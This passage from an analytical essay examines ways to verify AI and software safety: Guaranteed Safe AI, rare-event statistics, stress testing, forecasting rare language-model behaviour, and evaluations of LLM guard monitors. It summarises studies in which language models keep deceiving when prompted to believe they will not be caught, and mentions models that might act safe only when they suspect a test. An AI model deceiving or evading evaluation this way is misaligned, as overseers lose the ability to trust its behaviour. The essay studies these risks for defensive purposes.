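Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI systems in general. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the AI system meets the specification, or to bound the probability of harm. Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, to develop the proposal.

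By their definition, the world model should cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification and overestimate the possibilities where feasible. The storage agent's model fails this requirement, so the agent would not qualify as guaranteed safe. But the company could not have found the failure by examining the proof.

The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The last column of the table applies each level to the storage example.

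| Level | World model | Possible version for the storage agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Habits learned from earlier clean-ups |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network trained on old logs and bills |
| 2 | A learned source of cause-and-effect models, tested against models people have made | A learned map of which system needs which file, compared with some known cases |
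| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | The same map after engineers have checked every link |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | A model of the disks and power supply derived from physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule that the agent never permanently deletes anything |

For this plan, level 3 would be more useful than level 4. An engineer auditing the map might well notice that it omitted the recovery procedure, but could not use physics to work out which snapshot somebody had picked three years earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that physical laws alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. The level 5 rule protects the company whatever happens to the data centre, but means forgoing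 the savings from deletion.

Under the proposal, the world model should be a distribution over several possible models where probabilities make sense. Where they do not, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, the world model should contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier should prove the system safe for every one of them. This second approach resembles the uncertainty sets used in robust planning, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for modelling people. A model of the recovery could allow a tired engineer to follow the procedure, skip a step or restart the wrong machine, without predicting which will happen. The verifier would then have to prove that the recovery succeeds in every case.

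They also give a formula for a model that may be wrong. If a plan is proved safe over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is 97% for 30 steps and 37% for 1,000. If each day after the deletions is a step, it is about 81% for the seven months before the data centre failed. The calculation is sound, but ε has to include the chance that the model omits something, which is as hard to estimate as p in the earlier inequality.

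### Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI

Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that a proof is about the symbols in a model. He argued that the world is too complex, and its current state too hard to measure, for such proofs to strongly guarantee what an AI system will do. Nora Ammann and her co-authors had already replied to a similar objection in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Part of their reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on testing alone, since the storage company's tests had the same gap as its model. But it doesn't establish that the guarantee is strong, because builders can only write down the assumptions they know they are making, and nobody at the company knew they were making one about whether the old snapshot was needed.

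They also argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough for people to build an adequate model of it. This argument is somewhat convincing for a system that deliberately seeks power, because its success would depend on accurate predictions. It is barely convincing for accidents. The storage agent caused a disaster without predicting it, and a less accurate model would have made such a disaster more likely.

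Dickson's point about measurement seems to me the one that survives best for unmodelled events, though it applies unevenly. 

Proving that a lock stays shut without the right password requires a model of little more than the lock, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow uses like this. If an agent plans to reorganise a company's storage, checking the plan requires a model of everything the company might one day do with its files.

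Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that Guaranteed Safe AI has no way to deal with a world model that cannot represent the truth, so a policy could pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. They also call the approach static, because it verifies one policy with one model and does not account for what the agent will learn to do afterwards.

The main example is an agent that can either act honestly for a reward of 10 or deceive. Deception earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if the agent is caught, so honesty is better whenever the chance of being caught is above 45%. Suppose the true chance is 90%, but the agent's model cannot represent any chance above 10%. The agent's best estimate stays at 10% no matter how often it is caught. It therefore never stops deceiving, because it expects to earn 80 on average when it actually loses 80.

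The researchers tested this with six language models, using system prompts to give them different beliefs about the risk. Models with the overconfident prompt kept deceiving nearly every time, even as the chance of being caught approached certainty. This is fairly weak evidence about what models believe without such prompts, because the result may mostly show that models follow instructions.

The first criticism is partly unfair. The proposal accounts for uncertainty about the model and includes monitors that check its assumptions. The verifier's world model can also be separate from the agent's beliefs, so the verifier need not be overconfident even if the agent is. But Xu and colleagues and Dickson are both right that none of these measures helps with an event that every model omits and no monitor checks for.

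The system can be verified again whenever the agent, its tools or its surroundings change, which answers the criticism that verification is static. The DNS fault at AWS shows why this is needed, because later changes had introduced it. However, repeating a proof after every change takes a lot of work, and if an agent learns continuously, there may be no natural point at which to do it.

Xu and colleagues instead propose building agents that cannot hold dangerously optimistic beliefs, for example by never letting a risk-assessing component report a chance of failure below some minimum. In their experiment, models with a pessimistic prompt hardly ever deceived, even when there was no chance of being caught. This approach could work for a known risk, such as the failure of a data centre, but for an event that nobody has modelled there is no estimate to which a minimum could apply.

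## Operating records and the simulation of rare events

A system in daily use meets events that its designers never thought to model, so a long record without harm seems to be good evidence of how it handles them, which is where a proof is weakest. But for very rare events, the record has to be enormous to be good evidence.

### The rule of three

Suppose a plan has an unknown probability p of causing harm each time it runs. The chance that n independent runs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p were above the limit, a harmless record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

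After 300 harmless runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the chance of harm per run is at most about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million harmless runs, or about 4.7 million runs in total if one of them causes harm.

The 300 simulated years of the storage plan therefore prove very little. Even if none of them ended in data loss, the yearly risk could still be 1%, ten times the rate at which the data centre fails.

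Records of real use are weaker still when a plan leaves a dormant condition behind. If 1,000 companies let the agent delete their old snapshots and then ran for seven months without losing data, these 1,000 apparent successes would amount to only 583 company-years. If each company had its own data centre with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of failing, there would be a 56% chance that none of them failed. In that case, no company would have run a recovery, and the record would contain no information about how much harm the deletions would cause if a data centre failed. If all the companies shared one data centre, the record would cover only seven months of exposure to its failure.

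### Testing for extreme reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem early because they set very strict targets for software. A common target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not absurd, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

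A one-in-a-billion chance of failure is too low to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with that chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

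Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which testers removed bugs one at a time from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, a flight-control program handling ten inputs a second would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

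Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by observation requires running the software for a long time again.

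They also calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give the system even odds of lasting another t hours. For even odds of lasting a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. Anyone who claims more is relying on a prior belief that did not come from the testing, though that belief could be reasonable for a simple design that differs little from a trusted one.

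A developer's track record adds only limited evidence that a plan will succeed. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about its reliability beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this reasoning, an agent with ten successful clean-ups and no failures has a 1 in 12 chance of failing at the next, before anybody looks at the plan. The real chance of failure could be much lower, but ten successes are too few to show that.

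Separately written backups can still fail from a common cause. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider a case where they actually fail together once in ten million hours, 1,000 times as often. A tester who ran both programs for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might well conclude that the programs were independent.

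Experiments can detect this dependence in less reliable programs. In one that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same experiment on highly reliable programs would probably produce no joint failures and leave the dependence unmeasured, so β for those programs has to be estimated by means other than testing.

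### Driverless-car mileage

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table uses that rate as a benchmark and shows how far driverless cars would have to drive to support different claims. Its top row uses a confidence level that car makers sometimes accept for components.

| Claim | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
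| --- | --- | --- |
| Death rate no higher than the benchmark, with 50% confidence and no deaths | 64 million | 3 years |
| Death rate no higher than the benchmark, with 95% confidence and no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Estimate of the death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

Safer cars are harder to prove safe by test-driving because they produce fewer failures to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before companies sold the cars.

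Waymo reports that it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, across five metropolitan areas. Most of those miles were driven in the ordinary course of its business. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These percentages imply about three serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, and about 180 injury crashes, compared with over 1,000.

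Waymo called the data "unequivocal" when it announced the results on 24 September 2026. For ordinary driving on city streets, that is only a slight exaggeration, because chance is very unlikely to explain three crashes where 58 were expected. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It adjusts the figures for human drivers to account for the parts of each city where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people never reported. The result for serious injuries does not depend on the second adjustment.

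Waymo says deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the table, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance.

The record is much less informative about events that affect a whole city. Waymo counts crashes in which something touches its car, including those in which another driver hits a stationary Waymo car. It doesn't count delays to ambulances stuck behind its cars, so the 40-minute ambulance delay during the San Francisco blackout would not change the crash rate.

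Even with a better measure of harm, the relevant sample size would be closer to the number of cities multiplied by the number of years than to the number of miles driven. Hundreds of cars caught in the same blackout provide one trial of how the service copes with a blackout, however far they drive that evening. If five cities had each had a full-sized service for three years, the record would cover 15 city-years. Even if nothing had ever gone wrong, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 20% per city per year.

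The record also covers only the conditions in which the cars have driven. Waymo notes that none of its cities has much snow, so snow is missing from both its data and the human comparison. Its figures combine miles from many software versions, which gives the analysis more statistical power. But miles driven by an old version are evidence about the current one only if later changes didn't make the software worse.

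### Importance sampling

Simulation removes the need to wait, but a rare event is still rare in a realistic simulator. Suppose a plan causes harm in one simulated run in a million. The number of harmful runs typically varies by about its own square root, so estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 harmful runs, and therefore about 100 million runs in total. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10%, the formula used by Kalra and Paddock gives 384 million runs.

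At one second per run, 100 million runs would take one computer just over three years, which is manageable for a company with thousands of computers. A run with a language-model agent can easily take a minute, and 100 million of those would take the same computer 190 years.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making the dangerous events common and correcting for this afterwards. The tester runs an altered simulator and calculates

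P̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

The terms are:

- P̂ is the estimated probability of harm, and n is the number of runs.
- xᵢ is everything random that happened in run i, such as whether the data centre failed and which engineer was on duty.
- I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ended in harm and 0 if it did not.
- f(xᵢ) is the probability of those random events in the original simulator, and g(xᵢ) is their probability in the altered one.

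The fraction f/g is the weight of the run. If the altered simulator makes some chain of events 500 times as common as it should be, each run with that chain counts as 1/500 of a run. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average.

In the storage example, the data centre has a yearly failure probability of 0.001 in the original simulator. A tester could raise this to 0.5 and simulate 1,000 years. In about 500 of them the data centre fails, and in about 300 of those the recovery fails too. Each of these 300 years has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated yearly probability of data loss is 300 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0006, with a standard error of about 5% of that value. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 700,000 years for the same accuracy, and its first 1,000 years would most likely contain one data loss or none.

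A poor choice of g can make the estimate badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose a flood could also destroy the data, and the tester's changes happen to reduce its probability from 0.0004 in the original simulator to one in a million. A flood would then have a weight of 400, but 1,000 runs would have only a 0.1% chance of including one. The tester would nearly always get an estimate that omits the flood, and the runs would be consistent with one another. Choosing g well requires a fair idea of how the harm happens, which is often what the tester hopes to learn.

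### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use a search algorithm to discover how the harm comes about. They call any random influence on a system a disturbance, for example a gust of wind or another vehicle's movements. In an ordinary simulation these occur at random. In an adaptive stress test, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from rewards by trial and error, chooses them as follows:

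1. The tester specifies how probable each disturbance is in each situation, and which outcomes count as failures.
2. At each time step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance. The simulator moves forward one step, and the system under test responds as it normally would.
3. The algorithm's reward for the step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. This is a small penalty for a common disturbance and a large one for a rare one.
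4. If the run ends in a failure, there is usually no further penalty. If it ends safely, the algorithm loses an amount that depends on how far the system was from failing, such as the distance by which two aircraft missed each other.
5. The algorithm starts again with different choices and gradually favours those that earned the most.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most probable failure. For example, suppose one route to a collision needs three disturbances that each have a 10% chance, while another needs two with a 50% chance and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first route has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the second has a 1 in 40,000 chance, so the algorithm would favour the first.

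Without the penalty for improbability, the search would be nearly useless for many systems. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into a driverless car's lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no software could avoid. The penalty for missing a failure also matters, because the algorithm can use it to detect when it is getting closer to one.

The method works without access to the simulator's internals. Most simulators draw their random events from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. The algorithm can choose the seeds, observe how well each run goes and replay the promising ones. It can therefore test large existing simulators without a rewrite.

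Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Jeannin's team had checked by proof. They simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft, searched for the most likely near mid-air collisions and told the development team which categories they had found.

They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, did not. The same kind of comparison would work well for the storage agent. A tester could simulate the company with and without the old snapshots and search for the most likely events that cause data loss only when the snapshots are gone. If the simulator included data-centre failures and the full recovery procedure, the search should find the problem quickly, even if nobody had suspected the snapshots.

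Other researchers have adapted the method. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures of higher probability with less computing. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changed the reward to also account for how severe each failure was. This seems useful for AI agents, since the most likely failure may be trivial.

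*Algorithms for Validation*, a recent textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer (one of Lee's co-authors), Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, treats finding a failure separately from estimating its probability. The distinction matters because the most likely route to a collision may account for only a small part of the total risk. If 10,000 other routes are each half as likely, a search that finds the most likely one has found a real problem, but that route's probability is far too low an estimate of how often collisions occur.

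Shuo Feng and colleagues combined the two tasks in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously when this was most likely to cause a crash with the car under test, and normally otherwise. They removed uneventful moments, which make up most of driving, from the training data because the algorithm learns nothing from them. They then used importance weights to recover the crash rate in normal traffic. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The estimated crash rate is still only as realistic as the model of how people normally drive.

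### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

Companies test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release them to answer billions. A behaviour that never appears in testing may therefore be common in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, use the near misses in a small test to estimate how common such a behaviour will be.

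The method works because a model can answer the same query differently each time. A tester learns little from one refusal, because the probability of a harmful answer might have been 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability, q. They measure it for each test query, convert it to a score of −ln(−ln q), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare a query with such a high score is. The researchers extend that line to the number of queries expected in use.

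Suppose, as an invented example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability q of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least 1.7%. The tester has found a serious risk even though every query in the small test was very unlikely to produce a harmful answer.

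A model can also be risky without any such query, because low probabilities add up over many queries, as they do over the steps of a long plan.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information about 19 substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The average error was still equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is encouraging because an underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model, and because the method fits its line to only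 ten points.

Most of these experiments measured how likely a model was to produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than judging complete answers but is less realistic. The forecasts also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. If users invent a new way to get round the model's refusals, the earlier forecast does not account for it.

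Testing an agent's plan is also difficult because the tester must recognise a harmful output. Someone looking at the storage agent's deletions would have marked them all as acceptable. The method would then have forecast almost no risk, however many similar requests the tester used.

### Estimating risk without a failing example

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives two reasons: such inputs may be too rare for any search to find, and a model only pretending to be safe might behave well whenever it suspected a test.

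The proposal is to calculate the probability from the network itself. A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The method has these steps:

1. Describe the possible inputs with a probability distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions.
2. Calculate approximately how the first layer transforms this distribution, and describe the result with another simple distribution.
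3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Pass the final distribution through a detector, which is another network that flags catastrophic outputs, and read off the probability that it raises a flag.

The Center gives an example in which the detector flags an action only if 20 internal features are all active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No amount of sampling could produce such a figure. But the figure holds only if the features are independent. If an unusual situation that occurs once in a million inputs activated all 20, the true probability would be at least one in a million. This is the beta-factor problem within a single network. The Center regards finding the relevant structure as the main task.

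The method is still more a research direction than a tool. In the Center's experiments, it had not outperformed methods based on importance sampling. Nobody yet knows how to build a detector that would catch most catastrophes without flagging useful work. For the storage agent, such a detector would have to identify one particular snapshot as important, and the company could then have used it to check the plan directly.

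### Events the simulator never produces

In importance sampling, no choice of g can produce a data-centre failure if the simulator has no way to represent one. If the simulator can represent the failure but gives it a probability of zero, the tester can force it to happen in half the runs, but f is zero, so each of those runs has zero weight. The estimated probability of harm is then zero, even if 300 simulated companies lost their data.

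An adaptive stress test also avoids any disturbance with zero probability, because the logarithm of zero makes the penalty infinite. The forecasts for language models likewise extrapolate the trend among the queries that testers sampled. More computing power would make all of these results more precise without adding anything new.

The unweighted runs still show the conditional harm, about 60% here, so it would make sense to report that figure as well.

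Generating scenes makes it easier to add rare events to a simulation. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive video worlds. The simulator produces both camera images and lidar data, and engineers can request scenes that the cars have hardly ever recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The software learned from a huge range of videos, so engineers don't have to build each scene by hand.

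Generated scenes are useful for testing events that someone can describe. But they come with no reliable estimate of how often the event happens, so a test can only estimate the harm if it does happen. The scene may also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Few people know what a lidar reading inside a tornado should look like, for example, and a car that passes the test may have learned to handle only the generated tornado.

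## Experiments with language-model agents

Language models have learned from a lot of writing about how computer systems fail, so a guard built from one might recognise a dangerous deletion even if nobody has written a rule against it. Soteria's monitor, by comparison, blocks only what its rules forbid. Researchers have tested such language-model guards by giving them the record of an agent's work so far and checking whether they stop the agent before it causes harm. Other experiments use fault injection, making an agent's tools fail while it works.

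### Predicting consequences with SafePred

Most guards judge whether an action looks harmful at the moment the agent proposes it. Deleting old log files usually passes such a check, but an auditor who later needs those logs can't reconstruct what happened. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) use this example in *SAFEPRED* to argue that guards should predict consequences. In another of their examples, an agent gets a project running by changing the computer's main version of Python. This breaks the package manager and other essential services that relied on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the operating system.

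Their guard, SafePred, works with agents that operate a computer through its screens:

1. A language model turns written safety policies into a structured list, and adds a general rule that actions must serve the user's goal.
2. For each action the agent proposes, a language model acting as the world model predicts what will change on the screen. It also predicts how the action will affect the rest of the task, including anything the agent could not undo.
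3. The same model compares both predictions with the policies and gives the action a risk score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred explains the risk to the agent, which then revises its action and its plan.

The long-term prediction is a single description in words. Chen and colleagues chose this over simulating step by step because errors build up in long simulations. The prediction mostly concerns the agent's current task, so the world model is unlikely to mention an audit next year unless a policy mentions one.

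SafePred was tested on 100 desktop tasks from the prompt injection and model misbehaviour categories of the OS-Harm benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. The agent followed the policies on 87% of tasks without a guard and 99% with SafePred. HarmonyGuard, which also gives the agent feedback but does not predict consequences, reached 93%. The agent also completed more tasks with SafePred, 35% compared with 22%, although each task took about three times as long.

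Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the tasks as posing long-term risks, for example because the agent might write insecure code or make its work harder for a person to review. The agent followed the policies on 41 of these without SafePred and on all 44 with it. When the researchers removed the long-term prediction, the number fell back to 41, so the evidence that SafePred predicts delayed harm comes from three tasks. With a simple safety instruction in its prompt instead, the agent also followed the policies on all 44, but it completed only one task.

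The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these 44 tasks as 35%, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks. The results for the other 56 imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 (25%) with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guard. SafePred therefore made the agent slightly safer on long-term tasks without making it less useful, but most of its gain in usefulness came from the other 56 tasks.

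None of these runs continued until a delayed harm occurred. A language model judged each run when the agent finished, and the log-deletion example is not among the 44 tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations and do not represent delayed or cumulative harm.

### Forecasting and judging with JANUS

*JANUS* trains one model to forecast what will happen and then judge whether it is safe. In its main example, two tasks share a computer. An agent has set up the Unity game engine for light baking, which calculates the lighting of a 3D scene in advance. The setup needs OptiX 6, a graphics library, and runs on version R580 of the Nvidia graphics driver. The agent later plans to install version R590 so that the user can train a machine-learning model. In this scenario, OptiX 6 does not work with R590, so the update would break the light baking.

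The driver update is a normal step in preparing a computer for model training. To detect the danger, a guard needs a record of the earlier setup and of the conflict between the two versions. Both tasks use the driver, but the check of the new task would not normally cover the old one. The harm would appear the next time somebody tried to bake the lighting, which might be weeks later.

The guard, Vanguard, was built from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model. It reads the user's request and the record of the run so far, then writes three to six sentences about what the agent will probably do next. It then labels the run "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe", and only the last label stops the agent.

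The researchers trained Vanguard on 75,180 partial records from simulated tasks. For each record, the model wrote eight forecasts and made eight judgements from each forecast. Most of the reward for a judgement came from choosing the correct label. Half of the reward for a forecast depended on how well it matched the rest of the record, and half on whether it led to correct judgements. The second half matters because an accurate forecast can be full of details that have no bearing on safety.

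The experiments tested Vanguard with Qwen3-32B as the agent on 570 cases from LPS-Bench, which tests whether computer-using agents plan safely over many steps. The table includes two versions of Vanguard without forecasting and one version that received a summary of what the agent actually did next.

| Guard | Unsafe outcomes | Approximate number of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.2% | 480 |
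| Qwen3-8B without the new training (the best existing guard in the test) | 32.3% | 184 |
| Vanguard trained only to judge | 21.1% | 120 |
| Vanguard trained to forecast, but judging without a forecast | 16.3% | 93 |
| Vanguard | 7.5% | 43 |
| Vanguard shown the true future | 5.3% | 30 |

A little under half of the model's improvement over plain Qwen3-8B comes from training it to judge, and the rest comes from forecasting. Perfect forecasts of the agent's steps would have prevented only about 13 more unsafe outcomes. The remaining 30 occurred even though the guard had correct forecasts.

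The LPS-Bench results do not show how often Vanguard blocked safe work, and a guard that blocked every action would have scored 0%. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, the agent completed 68% of 97 harmless tasks both with and without Vanguard. This suggests that Vanguard does not hinder routine work, but it is weaker evidence about harmless driver updates and deletions, which a cautious guard is more likely to mistake for dangerous ones. The researchers trained each version only once and ran each test once, so small differences may be due to chance.

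Vanguard did much worse when it saw less of each run. When it saw only the first quarter, 49.8% of the LPS-Bench cases ended unsafely, compared with 27.9% when it saw half and 15.1% when it saw three quarters. Qwen3Guard, a guard that does not forecast, did better with the first quarter, at 33.2%. Vanguard seems to be good at recognising a danger once it has most of the evidence, but considerably less good at anticipating one from the start of a task.

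A guard that runs before every action also has to be fast. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model's forecast with a small network that keeps a running numerical summary of the task and takes about 25 milliseconds per action. In a test on unsafe long tasks, the guard intervened before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time. When it guarded agents as they worked, its safety rate was 72.9%, and the agents kept 90.4% of their usefulness. The two tests measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a guard will do as well in live use as on recorded tasks.

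### Identical actions with different histories

In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a guard uses the history. They wrote 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, but it violates a policy in only one of them. In one pair, the agent submits a review form to a marketing partner. The form contains totals for groups of customers in the harmless task, but in the other it combines details that identify individual customers with their purchase histories, which the company's policy forbids.

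Whether an agent's action violates a policy can depend on what has accumulated in a document, who will receive it, whether somebody has approved it, or whether the agent has drifted from the user's goal. Cong and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to judge an agent's final action. It caught 9% of the violations when given only the action and the policies. When it was also given the earlier steps and business records, and first worked out the facts relevant to the policies, it caught 96% of the violations and accepted 94% of the matching harmless actions.

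Four other models gave similar results, catching 7% to 13% of violations from the action alone and 88% to 97% with the reconstructed facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most, but also objected to 18% of the harmless actions.

Access to the history alone was not enough. A guard that applied fixed rules to all the earlier steps still missed 92% of the violations, while GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about the steps, missed 39%. In the partner example, a guard may find nothing wrong with any single step of filling in the form, so it has to track the form's contents and compare them with the recipient.

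The 9% figure is low partly because Cong and colleagues kept only cases in which no individual step revealed the violation, and they acknowledge that this makes the cases hard. The 96% figure is more informative, although the model already had the relevant approvals, recipients and policies. In a real company, finding those records may take most of the effort.

### The audit of a marketing agent

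Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by an online retailer's marketing agent, which drafted promotions, read customer data and sent campaigns to a marketing platform. The agent did well by the usual measures, completing 92% of its tasks and producing outcomes that broke a policy in only 8% of its workflows.

The audit found a "residual risk" of 61%, which in this benchmark means that violations remained in 61% of risky workflows despite a safeguard. The researchers checked the flagged actions by replaying them in an isolated copy of the system, and counted only those that would have caused a real policy violation. They used the results for analysis and did not block the live agent.

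One draft campaign contained internal prices. This was a dormant condition, since it could do no harm while the draft stayed inside the company. Sending the draft to the external marketing platform, an ordinary action for this agent, would have disclosed the prices.

This is useful evidence that a good record can hide dormant conditions in a system people use. But the trigger was much easier to foresee than a data-centre failure, because it was the agent's own next step. Checking each action took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost about 0.3 cents, which seems fast and cheap enough to use on any action that sends information outside a company.

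### Hazards outside the record

In all these tests, the hazard was placed where the guard could find it. The agent's record contains both the earlier light-baking setup and the customer data in the partner's form. In Vanguard's training tasks, language models wrote the tools' responses and another model kept only the runs that showed the intended risk, so the guard learned to recognise dangers that those models could invent.

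The storage agent's record does not contain the recovery procedure, so a guard that reads only that record cannot determine whether a company needs an old snapshot for recovery, even with more training. If it blocks 90% of the dangerous deletions, it also blocks 90% of the harmless ones.

A language model might use general knowledge to warn about the deletion, since companies have recovery procedures and these sometimes use old snapshots. The warning would be valuable if it led somebody to open the procedure, but blocking on that basis would mean blocking nearly every deletion of old files. Vanguard would probably have to label such a case "potentially unsafe", which lets the agent continue.

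Vanguard is also instructed to predict the agent's own next steps, using only the request and the record. A perfect forecast of those steps could therefore describe every deletion correctly and still omit the failure seven months later. Even the version given the true future received only the agent's next actions.

Guards that rely on learned simulators can also make mistakes about known hazards, because these simulators mispredict outcomes that depend on timing, randomness or unknown configuration, as Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues found in *False Prophets* (2026).

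The guards can still be useful, because many harmful plans conflict with something already in the record, and people miss such conflicts too. But the fall from 84.2% to 7.5% measures only how well a guard connects facts it has, not how often it would catch an event missing from both the record and its training.

### Making an agent's tools fail

Fault injection does not depend on whether a guard expects the fault. The researcher causes it and records what happens. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, did this with 20 tasks such as booking meetings and handling customer returns. A program between the agent and its tools occasionally replaced a normal response with a fault, for example:

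- a timeout, which may disappear if the agent tries again
- a refusal because the agent has made too many requests
- an incomplete response
- a response whose format has changed since somebody wrote the tool's description.

Gupta ran 1,280 trials with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, while Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures. With a medium level of faults, the Gemini agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) using ReAct and 35 of 52 (67.3%) using Reflexion. Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler approach to retrying works better. This is plausible, but with so few faults, a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

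In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults based on problems that developers had reported with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source projects, used GPT-4o to classify the failures, and injected six types in roughly the reported proportions. A tool could return an error, a wrong character, wrong words or the wrong type of data, or it could respond late or not at all. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit errors, and 91% were permanent, meaning that retrying would not help.

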